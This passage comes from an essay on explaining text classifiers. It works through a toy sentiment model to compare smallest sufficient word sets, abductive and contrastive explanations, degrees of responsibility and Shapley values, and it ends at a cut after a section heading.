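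Bernstein doubts that trumping is a separate category. Her example is a safe that locks at midnight in response to the first command of the day. If the safe selects the first command as soon as it arrives, the second is cut off, and this is ordinary pre-emption. If the safe only checks at midnight which came first, both commands get through, and she considers this a kind of overdetermination. By her reasoning, the original sentiment program would be a case of pre-emption and the rewritten one a case of overdetermination, even though they always give the same scores.

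Whether "good" is a backup for "nice" depends on which effect we want to explain. If the effect is a score of exactly 0.7, "nice" is an ordinary cause, because without it "good" gives only 0.6. The two words are redundant only for a looser effect, such as a score of at least 0.6.

Philosophers face the same choice. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, then without her throw the bottle would have broken slightly later. If we count that as a different breaking, her throw is a cause in the ordinary sense. Lewis resisted this move because it produces too many causes. For example, if a full stomach slows a poison, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of death. The choice is less awkward for a sentiment score, since a user can reasonably want to know either why a review scored exactly 0.9 or why it counted as favourable at all.

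### Sharing responsibility between substitutes

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether something is a cause with a number, the *degree of responsibility*. A cause's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each winning voter has a degree of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

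In the movie sentence, the changes are removals of other words. The outcome also has to survive those removals as long as the word in question stays. The results depend on which outcome needs explaining:

| Outcome | "good" | "nice" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score of at least 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Score of at least 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A score of 0.9 requires both "very" and "good", and "nice" makes no difference. When all three words are present, removing any one of them leaves the score at 0.7 or above. But if "good" is already gone, removing "nice" takes the score below 0.7, and if "nice" is already gone, removing either of the other two does the same. "Very" never affects whether the score reaches 0.6.

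So "nice" ranks below "very" for explaining the exact score, but above it for explaining why the review scored at least 0.6. Neither ranking is wrong, because they explain different facts about the score.

These numbers are based on a description in which the score depends directly on the words. Chockler and Halpern show that a more detailed description can change the result. If the description includes only that the bottle breaks when either Suzy or Billy throws, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hits, Billy's degree falls to 0. Suzy's is then 1, or 1/2 if we exclude the case where she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw somehow misses. Similarly, if the description of the sentiment program includes which rule fired, "nice" gets 0 for all three outcomes, because its rule never fired.

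Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence an advantage because it moves the argument to which description is better. For a programmer, the better description is probably the one with the rules. Someone who sees only the scores has no basis for including the rules.

Some evidence suggests that people think about responsibility in roughly this way. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants judged how responsible individuals were for a group's result in a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's approach predicted the judgements better than a simple test of whether the result would have changed without the individual. However, readers may not judge words in the same way as participants judged people.

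### Several sufficient sets at once

A prediction can have more than one smallest sufficient set. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical lender that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three smallest sufficient sets: age and purpose, credit score, and bank balance. If the lender mentions only age and purpose, the applicant can't tell whether the credit score mattered at all, or mattered more than age.

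Biradar and colleagues propose finding all the sets and combining them into a score for each feature. One of their scores, the responsibility index, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the feature. They named it after Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, but the two can differ. The sets for a movie score of at least 0.7 are {"nice"} and {"very", "good"}, so the index is 1 for "nice" and 1/2 for each of the other two words, while the degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all three.

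Another of Camburu and colleagues' hand-written models scores the taste of a beer. It assigns each opinion word to the nearest word for an aspect of the beer, such as "tastes" or "smell", and if several favourable words belong to taste, it uses the strongest. "Good" and "refreshing" are both worth 0.6, so "Tastes good, refreshing" scores 0.6 and has two equally good sufficient sets, {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}.

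This case is closer to pure overdetermination than that of "good" and "nice", because the two words have the same value and the rules give neither priority. Removing only one of them has no effect. The averaged values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each opinion word. They give the two opinion words equal credit but don't show that either would be enough by itself.

Many methods return only one set. A user who sees {"Tastes", "good"} might expect the score to fall without "good", and it wouldn't. Carter and colleagues designed their method, *sufficient input subsets*, to find several. The user chooses a threshold that the score must reach, and the method works as follows:

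1. Starting from the full text, mask the word whose loss lowers the score least, and repeat until no words are left.
2. Put words back, beginning with the last one masked, until the score reaches the threshold. These words are the first set.
3. Mask that set permanently and repeat the process with the remaining words. Stop when they can't reach the threshold.

In one beer review, which mentioned vanilla, bourbon and toffee among other things, the method found three separate sets of words, each enough on its own for a favourable prediction about the aroma.

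However, the method's sets never share a word, so it misses the second set in "Tastes good, refreshing", as Camburu and colleagues point out. Once it has found {"Tastes", "good"} and masked both words, only "refreshing" is left. That word scores 0 without "Tastes", so the method stops. The leftover words are guaranteed not to reach the threshold together, but this doesn't make them irrelevant, since "refreshing" was left over only because "Tastes" had already been used.

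Carter and colleagues had good reason to keep the sets separate, because otherwise there could be far too many to compute or read. If any 10 of a review's 20 opinion words were enough, there would be 184,756 smallest sets, but at most two could be chosen without sharing any words.

In the sentence about the movie, the threshold also determines which words appear in the sets. With a threshold of 0.9, "very" and then "good" are the last words masked, so the first set is {"very", "good"}. The remaining words score only 0.7, which is too low for a second set. A threshold of 0.7 gives the same first set and then {"nice"}. With a threshold of 0.6, the sets are {"good"} and {"nice"}, and "very" is in neither. At each threshold, the words in the sets are the same ones that had some responsibility for the corresponding outcome in the table above.

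### When removal creates a second set

Some extra sets are produced by the removal of words and don't reflect how the model handled the original text. Camburu and colleagues show this with "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." The taste model assigns the first "amazing" to taste and the second to smell, so only the first one affects the taste score, which is 1. (Their figure gives 0.6, but their own rules give 1.)

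"Tastes" and the first "amazing" form a sufficient set, as expected. But "Tastes" and the second "amazing" also score 1 when all other words are masked. Masking "smell" leaves "Tastes" as the nearest aspect word, so the model assigns the second "amazing" to taste, which it doesn't do in the full sentence.

This second set looks like a genuine alternative, and a method that returns a single set could return this one. If the method masks "smell" first, it can then mask either "amazing" without lowering the score, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. The averaged values handle this case better. They give the first "amazing" 0.42 and the second 0.08, but they also give "smell" −0.08 for an effect that appears only when the first "amazing" is missing.

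One way to detect such a set is to restore the other words a few at a time. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" score 1, but restoring "smell" changes the taste score to 0. In "Tastes good, refreshing", both sets still score 0.6 after the missing word is restored. In the movie sentence, "very" and "good" still score 0.9 whichever other words are restored. Biradar and colleagues include a stricter version of this check in their definition, which requires the result to stay the same however the features outside the set change.

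## The set answer: "very" and "good" as the smallest sufficient set

The set is easier to define than the other explanation of the 0.9. Camburu and colleagues define a minimal sufficient subset as a set of words that produces the original score when all the other words are removed, and that contains no smaller set that does the same.

Only two rows in the table of eight scores reach 0.9: the row for "good" and "very", and the row for all three words. The three words together fail the size condition, because removing "nice" doesn't change the score. Both "good" and "very" are needed, since "good" alone scores 0.6 and "very" alone scores 0. Of the 1,024 versions of the sentence, 256 contain both "very" and "good" and score 0.9, but all except the pair alone include words that can be removed without changing the score.

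### How close counts as the same

Camburu and colleagues ask only for "(almost) the same" prediction. The definition needs this allowance because removing even an unimportant word usually shifts a trained network's output a little. Like the thresholds in the previous section, the size of the allowance determines which words are in the explanation.

| Largest difference from 0.9 that counts as the same | Minimal sufficient subsets |
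|---|---|
| below 0.2 | {"very", "good"} |
| 0.2 to just below 0.3 | {"very", "good"} and {"nice"} |
| 0.3 to just below 0.9 | {"good"} and {"nice"} |
| 0.9 or more | the empty set |

The pair {"very", "good"} is the only answer by Camburu and colleagues' standard, a gap of 0.1. But a film distributor sorting reviews into good and bad might reasonably treat scores of 0.7 and 0.9 as the same, and would then have to accept {"nice"} as well.

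### The argument from what the program reads

The earlier argument from the code, set out in full, goes like this:

1. The program stops at the first rule that matches. Here that is the rule for "very good", so the program never reads "nice".
2. A word that the program never reads played no part in producing the score.
3. A word that played no part in producing the score has no importance for it.
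4. So "nice" has no importance for the 0.9, and a ranking that puts it above "very" is wrong.

This argument is attractive because it concerns what actually happened, not versions of the sentence that nobody wrote. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a step-by-step trace of the computation is always available as an explanation and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. The paper argues that such traces explain neural networks poorly because they are rarely concise or illuminating, but the trace for the four-rule model fits on one line.

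"Reads" is too loose a word, though. A program that searches for "very good" from the left has to pass over "nice", which comes earlier in the sentence, and it passes over "movie" too, but it never tests whether the text contains "nice". So the argument has to be that a word has no importance if the program never tests for it.

That claim is false for some very simple programs. The four-rule model is a *decision list*, a series of if-then rules in which the first matching rule gives the answer. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example with two possible answers, here called yes and no. If features 1 and 2 both equal 1, the answer is no. Otherwise, the answer is yes if feature 3 is not 1, and no if it is.

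When every feature equals 1, the first rule fires and the program never checks feature 3. Yet feature 3 is enough for a no by itself, because the program can't return yes while that feature equals 1. Getting a yes would require changing feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2.

The movie sentence has this structure if the outcome to explain is a score of at least 0.7. "Very" and "good" are features 1 and 2, and "nice" is feature 3. "Nice" is a sufficient set for that outcome, even though the program never tests for it. An advocate of sufficient sets therefore can't use the argument from the code as a general defence, because that argument would exclude sets that the definition accepts.

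Testing for a feature doesn't make it important either. In another of Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's examples, a rule tests four features before giving its answer, but two of them guarantee that answer whatever the values of the other two.

### Different programs, same scores

The argument also fails for other programs with the same scores, such as the earlier one that returns the highest score it finds. Another computes the score from the dividends using only arithmetic. Let g be 1 if the text contains "good" and 0 otherwise, and define n the same way for "nice" and p for "very good".

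score = 0.6g + 0.7n + 0.3p − 0.6gn − 0.1pn

This formula gives the same result as the four rules on every text, but it always tests for all three phrases. In the movie sentence, "nice" adds 0.7 in one term and subtracts 0.6 and 0.1 in two others, for a total of 0. Because "nice" took part in the calculation, the argument from the code no longer applies.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give two reasons for implementation invariance, the axiom that models with identical outputs should get the same explanation. First, attribution means assigning credit or blame for the output to the input, and that definition doesn't involve the implementation. Second, a network may have more adjustable parameters than its function needs, so training from different starting points can produce the same function with different parameters. They think an explanation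 that depends on the starting point is undesirable.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate the axiom. They pass credit backwards through the network one layer at a time, using differences between outputs where other methods use gradients. The chain rule holds for gradients, so the intermediate steps don't affect the result, but it generally doesn't hold for differences. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom.

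Accepting implementation invariance means giving up the argument from the code, but not the set, which depends only on the eight scores. The Shapley ranking also satisfies the axiom, because it too depends only on those scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues faced a similar problem with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Their method, integrated gradients, raises the two inputs together in a straight line from the baseline. The first input is smaller all the way, so it gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be added gives each input half the credit. Both methods satisfy implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result "somewhat subjective". Camburu and colleagues knew of no other earlier hint that a prediction could have two true explanations.

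One can also reject the axiom. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction. They note that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and leave the merits of this assumption for later discussion. The sentiment programs make the same predictions, so they are a counterexample unless stopping at the first match counts as the same reasoning as adding up five terms.

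The difference matters to anyone who edits the code. Suppose a programmer lowers the score for "very good" from 0.9 to 0.65. The original program gives the movie sentence 0.65, because it still stops at the first rule. The program that returns the highest score gives 0.7, because "nice" now has the highest score.

Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, makes the same point about systems that do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. A system that stores a separate answer for every pair of numbers can make the same predictions as one that applies a single shared rule. Changing the shared rule affects many pairs at once, but changing a stored answer can leave the other pairs unchanged.

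Lžičař also compiled two different programs into small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Both programs check whether the previous symbol is *a* and the current one is *b*, a rule much like the one for "very good". The two networks gave the same output at all 98 positions in 30 test sequences. Experiments on their intermediate steps could distinguish a correct account of the internals from the named alternatives, but the experiments relied on information from the compiler about what those steps were.

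Trained networks don't come with that information. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looked for the algorithm inside small networks trained on a simple logical function. It found many subnetworks that computed the function perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. Most neural networks also use every word in their arithmetic, as the five-term formula does, so "the program never reads it" would rarely exclude a word.

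### Sufficient whatever the other words are

There is a better reason to leave out "nice", and it comes from a stricter definition of sufficiency. Camburu and colleagues' conditions test a set in only one situation, with all the other words missing. An *abductive explanation* has to work in every situation. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define it as a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped. If v is the input, κ is the model and X is the set, the guarantee is:

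for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

If words can only be removed, {"very", "good"} meets this definition, because all 256 versions that keep both words score 0.9. It also meets the definition if any word can replace any of the other eight, because the top rule depends only on the phrase "very good".

Replacement makes the definition much more demanding for other sentences. "The movie was nice" scores 0.7, and its minimal sufficient subset is {"nice"}. But if the first three words can be replaced with anything, two neighbouring ones could become "very good", which would raise the score to 0.9. One way to guarantee exactly 0.7 is to fix "movie" as well, so that the two remaining free words are not next to each other. The explanation then becomes {"movie", "nice"}, although "movie" is included only to prevent "very good" from appearing.

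La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) faced a similar problem in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, where they tested trained sentiment networks on film reviews and tweets of up to 100 words. If any word could replace those outside the explanation, the explanation would usually have to be the whole text. They therefore limited the replacements, for instance to words that the network represents by similar lists of numbers. The limits had to be tight. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", even letting each word's numbers vary within a radius of 0.1 made the explanation include every word.

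The guarantees can also reveal bias. Suppose a director's name should not affect a review's predicted sentiment. If every guaranteed set includes the name, then some permitted change to the name alone would change the prediction, and the model is biased in that sense.

### "Why" and "why not"

An abductive explanation shows why the model made this prediction. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) relate it to a *contrastive explanation*, which shows why the model didn't make a different one. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to change the prediction while all the others stay the same. Again, every feature in the set is needed.

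The movie sentence has two contrastive explanations, {"very"} and {"good"}. Removing either word lowers the score to 0.7, so removing both words is more than necessary. Removing "nice" doesn't change the score.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa, so each kind determines the other. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Here, an abductive explanation needs a word from {"very"} and a word from {"good"}, so it must be {"very", "good"}. A contrastive explanation needs only one word from {"very", "good"}, so it is either {"very"} or {"good"}.

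If an explanation left out "very", the word could be removed and the score would fall, so the explanation would not guarantee the score.

This duality can also reveal missing explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues use a model that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, it predicts "reads", and they give "short" and "new thread" together as the only abductive explanation. But by their rules, making the text long would change the prediction, while changing the thread would do so only if the author were also unknown. The contrastive explanations are therefore length alone, and thread and author together. An abductive explanation must include a feature from each, so "short" and "known author" together form a second one.

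It also follows that a feature is in some abductive explanation exactly when it is in some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. For a score of exactly 0.9, "nice" is in no explanation of either kind. This is what the argument from the code was meant to show, and it holds for every program with the same outputs. Marques-Silva and Huang call such features irrelevant, and they object to Shapley values partly because these can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

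But "nice" is irrelevant only to the exact score. For a score of at least 0.7, the two sufficient sets from the previous section are the abductive explanations, and the contrastive explanations are {"nice", "very"} and {"nice", "good"}, which have only "nice" in common.

### Finding the sets

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to delete features one at a time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, describe the standard procedure:

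1. Start with all the features in the explanation.
2. Choose one and check whether the others still guarantee the prediction without it.
3. If they do, drop it permanently. If not, keep it.
4. Continue until every feature has had one check.

The movie sentence needs ten checks, and "very" and "good" remain at the end regardless of the order of the checks. One pass is enough because a set that guarantees the prediction still guarantees it when features are added. So if removing a feature from a large set loses the guarantee, removing it from any subset does too.

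Plain masking doesn't have this property. In the beer review with two occurrences of "amazing", restoring "smell" changed the score of a set that had been sufficient. The score may also rise again after it first falls below the threshold, so Carter and colleagues keep masking past that point.

If there are several explanations, the order of deletion determines which one the procedure finds. Take "The movie was nice" again, with any replacements allowed. Going from left to right, the procedure drops "the", keeps "movie", drops "was" and keeps "nice". If it starts by dropping "movie", it has to keep the other three words. No word can be removed from either explanation, but only {"movie", "nice"} is as small as possible.

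Finding the smallest explanation is harder. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that deletion takes a number of checks proportional to the number of features, while the smallest explanation requires optimisation over hitting sets. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) gives a method that proposes a small candidate and looks for a counterexample, a change to the other features that alters the prediction. Any valid explanation must include at least one of the features that changed, so the next candidate is the smallest hitting set, meaning the smallest set that contains at least one changed feature from every counterexample so far.

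For the movie sentence, the search could start with the empty set and find that removing "very" changes the score. It would then try {"very"} and find that removing "good" changes the score. The next candidate, {"very", "good"}, has no counterexample.

Finding these explanations is slow for large models. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding even one abductive explanation is NP-hard for decision lists, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. This is surprising because people often choose decision lists for seeming easy to understand, though the lists used in practice gave little trouble in their experiments. For general neural networks, each check of whether a set is sufficient is NP-hard, and the number of checks needed to find the smallest explanation can grow exponentially with the number of features.

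Bassan and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by using a *neural additive model*, a simpler kind of network that computes a number from each feature separately and adds the numbers up. Their method sorts the features by how far each could push the total towards the opposite decision, then finds the smallest explanation by repeatedly halving the sorted list. After sorting, the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But such a model has no interactions between features, so it could not add the extra 0.3 for "very good".

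*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) covers models with terms that depend on several features, like those in the five-term formula. It proves that such terms make the smallest explanation as hard to find as in a general network, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per term. Efficient methods are possible if the terms overlap only a little, or if the explanation meets a stricter requirement called strong sufficiency. On nine benchmarks, the paper's methods found much smaller explanations than standard deletion, often in less time.

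Strong sufficiency lets a feature outside the explanation take different values in different terms. This makes the terms easy to check separately, but it would change the explanation of the movie sentence. With "very" and "good" fixed, "nice" could be absent from the term that adds 0.7 and present in the two terms that subtract. The total would be 0.6 + 0 + 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the explanation would have to include "nice" to guarantee 0.9. If the same model were written with a single term for all three words, {"very", "good"} would be enough again. Strong sufficiency therefore violates implementation invariance, and "nice" could appear in an explanation just because of how someone wrote the formula.

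Methods for general networks are getting faster too. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports an average of about 36 seconds per explanation, compared with 8,815 seconds for an earlier method. But those explanations contained 699 features on average, far too many for a person to make sense of.

### What the set leaves out

The set {"very", "good"} doesn't show which of its words matters more. It also leaves out both "nice" and "movie", so a reader can't tell from it that "nice", unlike "movie", can stand in for "good".

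A set can also leave out words that the model used to calculate the score. Camburu and colleagues give the example "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." Their model of overall sentiment adds the scores for the three aspects and limits the total to between −1 and 1. Appearance gets 1, smell 0.6 and taste −0.6, so the total is 1.

The smallest sufficient set is {"amazing", "appearance"}, which scores 1 by itself. "Good smell" and "bad taste" cancel out, so neither is in the set. A brewer who saw only this explanation would not learn that the reviewer disliked the taste. Camburu and colleagues think users may well want to see a genuine cancellation like this one.

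Their set also isn't the only one. Masking can attach an opinion word to a different aspect, as in the review with two occurrences of "amazing". With "appearance" masked, "amazing" can go with "smell" or "taste", so {"amazing", "smell"} and {"amazing", "taste"} also score 1.

In *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) object to masking all the unfavourable words when testing the favourable ones, since the favourable ones may then naturally be enough. They propose leaving the unfavourable words in. With "bad taste" still in the review, "amazing appearance" scores only 0.4, and "good smell" is also needed to bring the score back to 1.

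The abductive definition gives the same four words if removal is the only permitted change. Removing "amazing" lowers the score to 0, and removing "appearance", "good" or "smell" lowers it to 0.4. Each of these words is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself, and the only abductive explanation contains all four. "Good smell" is now included because it makes up for the bad taste. "Bad" and "taste" are still missing because removing both would raise the total to 1.6, which the model caps at 1.

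## The averaged answer: how Shapley values rank the three words

Shapley values give every word a number, including the words that the set leaves out. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members, and Camburu and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two explanations to that purpose. A fair division depends on what each member would have added to every smaller group, whereas the set contains only the members that the full group can't do without.

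A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the model's sentiment score over all the orders in which the words could be added. "Good", "nice" and "very" can be added in six orders.

| Order of arrival | "good" adds | "nice" adds | "very" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good", "nice", "very" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "good", "very", "nice" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "nice", "good", "very" | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
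| "nice", "very", "good" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| "very", "good", "nice" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "very", "nice", "good" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 |

Shapley values rank the three words in the order "good", "nice", "very". (Camburu and colleagues print 0.116 for "very", truncating 0.11666... instead of rounding it.) The full sentence has ten words and therefore 3,628,800 possible orders, but adding any of the other seven words never changes the score, and "good", "nice" and "very" appear in each of their six possible orders equally often. So the averages for these three words stay the same, and the other seven words get 0.

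"Nice" gets credit in the four of the six orders where it is added before the phrase "very good" is complete. "Very" gets credit only when "good" has already been added.

The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of words that are present when word i arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words and |S| the number already present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. With three words it is 1/3 when no other word is present, 1/6 for each single word and 1/3 when both others are present. For "very", that gives:

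1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.117

The dividends lead to the same numbers more quickly, because the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the words in its set:

- "good": 0.6 + 0.3/2 − 0.6/2 − 0.1/3 = 0.417
- "nice": 0.7 − 0.6/2 + 0/2 − 0.1/3 = 0.367
- "very": 0 + 0.3/2 + 0/2 − 0.1/3 = 0.117

"Very" has no score of its own, so it gets half of the +0.3 it produces with "good", minus a third of the 0.1 correction for all three words. "Nice" starts from 0.7 and loses 0.3 through its overlap with "good".

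### The axioms and the equal split

The main argument for dividing the score this way is that no other division satisfies all four standard axioms: efficiency, the null-player axiom, symmetry and additivity.

Efficiency requires the Shapley values to add up to the score of the full sentence minus the score with no words, which is 0.9. They do, since 2.5/6 + 2.2/6 + 0.7/6 = 0.9.

Under the null-player axiom, a word gets 0 if adding it never changes the score, whatever other words are present. This covers "movie" but not "nice", which raises the score from 0 to 0.7 when it is added first. Descriptions of the axiom are often looser. In a 2010 paper quoted by Marques-Silva and Huang, Strumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of using Shapley values to explain models, promise a contribution of 0 to a feature with "no influence on the prediction". A reader could easily take that to cover "nice",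 because deleting "nice" from the movie sentence leaves the prediction at 0.9.

Symmetry requires two words to have equal values if they add the same amount to every combination of the other words. No two of the three words meet this condition, so symmetry alone does not constrain their values. Additivity applies when one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores. It requires each word's value in the first model to be the sum of its values in the other two.

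The equal split comes from using symmetry and additivity together. One can write the four-rule model as a sum of small models, one for each dividend. The small model for "very" and "good" returns 0.3 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. The two words are interchangeable in this small model, so each must get 0.15. "Good" also scores 0.6 by itself, but that score belongs to a different small model and doesn't affect the split of the 0.3.

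A linguist might find this odd, because if "very" modifies "good", then "good" should get only its own 0.6 and "very" should get the whole 0.3. One could also argue that "very" should get nothing, because it has no effect without a word to intensify. The axioms exclude both views, and I can think of no fact about the four-rule model that would decide between them.

The ranking does not require an equal split of the 0.3 surplus. With every other dividend unchanged, "good" stays first as long as "very" gets less than two thirds of the surplus, and "very" stays below "nice" however the surplus is divided. If "very" gets all of it, "very" and "good" tie at 0.267, below "nice" at 0.367.

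### A minimum and a maximum

The equal split also explains why the two numbers share the credit equally in the earlier puzzle about the smaller of 1 and 3. With a baseline of 0, neither number produces anything without the other, so the entire result of 1 is a surplus, and each number gets 0.5. Camburu and colleagues treat the puzzle as an early hint of their two explanations, but it matches them only loosely. Against that baseline, the smallest sufficient set contains both numbers, so the puzzle is about how to share credit within one set rather than whether to credit a word outside it.

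A maximum is closer to the case of "nice". In a user study, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who created SHAP, described three people with scores of 5, 4 and 0 who earn money according to the highest score among them. The first person would earn 5 alone and the second would earn 4, but together they earn 5, so their contributions overlap by 4. Shapley values subtract half of this overlap from each of them, which gives the three people 3, 2 and 0. The smallest sufficient set contains only the first person.

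According to Camburu and colleagues, all the participants answered 3, 2 and 0, and Lundberg and Lee took this as support for Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues object that the study omits the number of participants and the instructions they received. The story itself may matter as much, because people who divide money tend to think about what the runner-up deserves. The same people might answer differently if asked which score determined the payout.

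### What it means for a word to be absent

So far, we have deleted absent words from the sentence. Marques-Silva and Huang use another common definition, which averages the model's outputs over all possible values of the absent features, weighting each value equally. For the movie sentence, this means keeping each absent word at random half the time.

The starting point is then 0.5625 instead of 0, because that is the average of the eight scores with all three words left to chance. This leaves only 0.3375 to divide. "Good" gets 0.158, "nice" 0.096 and "very" 0.083. The order stays the same, but the lead of "nice" over "very" shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.01.

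The lead of "nice" over "very" shrinks because "nice" gets its credit when "very good" is incomplete, and the phrase is now often complete by chance. If absent words stay in the text with probability p, the lead is (1 − p)(0.25 − 0.45p), which reaches zero at p = 5/9. Above that, "very" ranks ahead of "nice", though "good" stays first throughout. At p = 0.75, for example, "very" gets 0.046 and "nice" gets 0.024.

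A different baseline can reverse the ranking. Suppose we compare the review with one that already contains "nice". The score then starts at 0.7 and rises to 0.9 only when both "very" and "good" are present. Each of them gets 0.1 and "nice" gets 0, which agrees with the set. These values explain why the review scored 0.9 instead of 0.7, while the original ones explain why it scored 0.9 instead of 0. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports initial experiments in which baselines looked even more problematic than averaging, but a suitable baseline removes the conflict for this sentence.

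Removing a word can also change how the model interprets the remaining words. Camburu and colleagues show this with "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" and a model that scores only the smell of a beer. Like the taste model, it assigns each sentiment word to the nearest aspect word, so it assigns "peculiar" to "smell" and gives a score of −0.3. The smallest sufficient set is {"peculiar", "smell"}, but the Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", +0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar".

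"Horrible" describes the taste, yet it gets slightly more weight than "peculiar", which describes the smell. This is because masking "Tastes" leaves "smell" as the only aspect word, so the model applies "horrible" to the smell and the score drops to −1. If both aspect words always stay in and only the opinion words can be masked, "peculiar" gets the full −0.3 and "horrible" gets 0.

The weight on "Tastes" is easier to defend. The opinion about taste doesn't affect the model's output, but without the word "Tastes" the model would apply "horrible" to "smell". If words can only be removed, the abductive explanation is {"Tastes", "peculiar", "smell"}.

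Camburu and colleagues then change "horrible" to "amazing", which leaves the smell score at −0.3. They report very different values, with "peculiar" now ranked first at −0.27. Those values contain an error. They follow if "amazing", "peculiar" and "smell" together score −0.7, but the model's rules give 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. With the correct score, "Tastes" gets −0.33, "amazing" 0.17, "peculiar" −0.15 and "smell" 0.02. The correction strengthens their point, because the top-ranked word is now about taste.

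Shapley values recover some of what the smallest sufficient set omits. In the review that describes an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, "bad" gets −0.23, although neither "bad" nor "taste" is in that set. But "smell" gets 0.15, "appearance" 0.12 and "taste" 0.03, even though the model treats all three aspects alike.

### The objection from relevance

Marques-Silva and Huang think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of how to remove words. They argue that an irrelevant feature, one that appears in no abductive explanation, should get an importance of 0 and certainly shouldn't outrank a relevant one. By their argument, "nice" shouldn't rank above "very" for a score of exactly 0.9.

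Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) first made the argument at length in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They checked every function of four yes-or-no features and found that in 61.72% of them, at least one input has an irrelevant feature with a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. Marques-Silva and Huang also counted the cases in which the two values have the same sign, as those of "nice" and "very" do, and found them in 11.65% of the functions.

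These percentages count a function if the problem occurs for any of its 16 inputs. The rates per input are much lower, about 10% for any such reversal and about 1% for reversals with matching signs. For decision trees trained on six small datasets, the rates ranged from 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that for any number of features from four up, there is a function in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. Their smallest example returns 1 if feature 4 is on and exactly two of the first three features are on. With all four on, it returns 0. Having the first three on guarantees that result whether or not feature 4 is on, so feature 4 is irrelevant. Yet feature 4 gets a Shapley value of 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each.

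Feature 4 scores 0.17 because the function never returns 1 when that feature is off, so fixing it on doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Feature 4 matters a good deal to the function overall, even though it has no effect on this particular output of 0.

The proof shows that such functions exist at every size, but not that they are common. Huang and Marques-Silva give a lower bound on the number of functions with a reversal, which they describe as fairly loose. For four features the bound is one function, while the full count found 40,448. For five features the bound is 15 out of more than four billion.

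### Different questions

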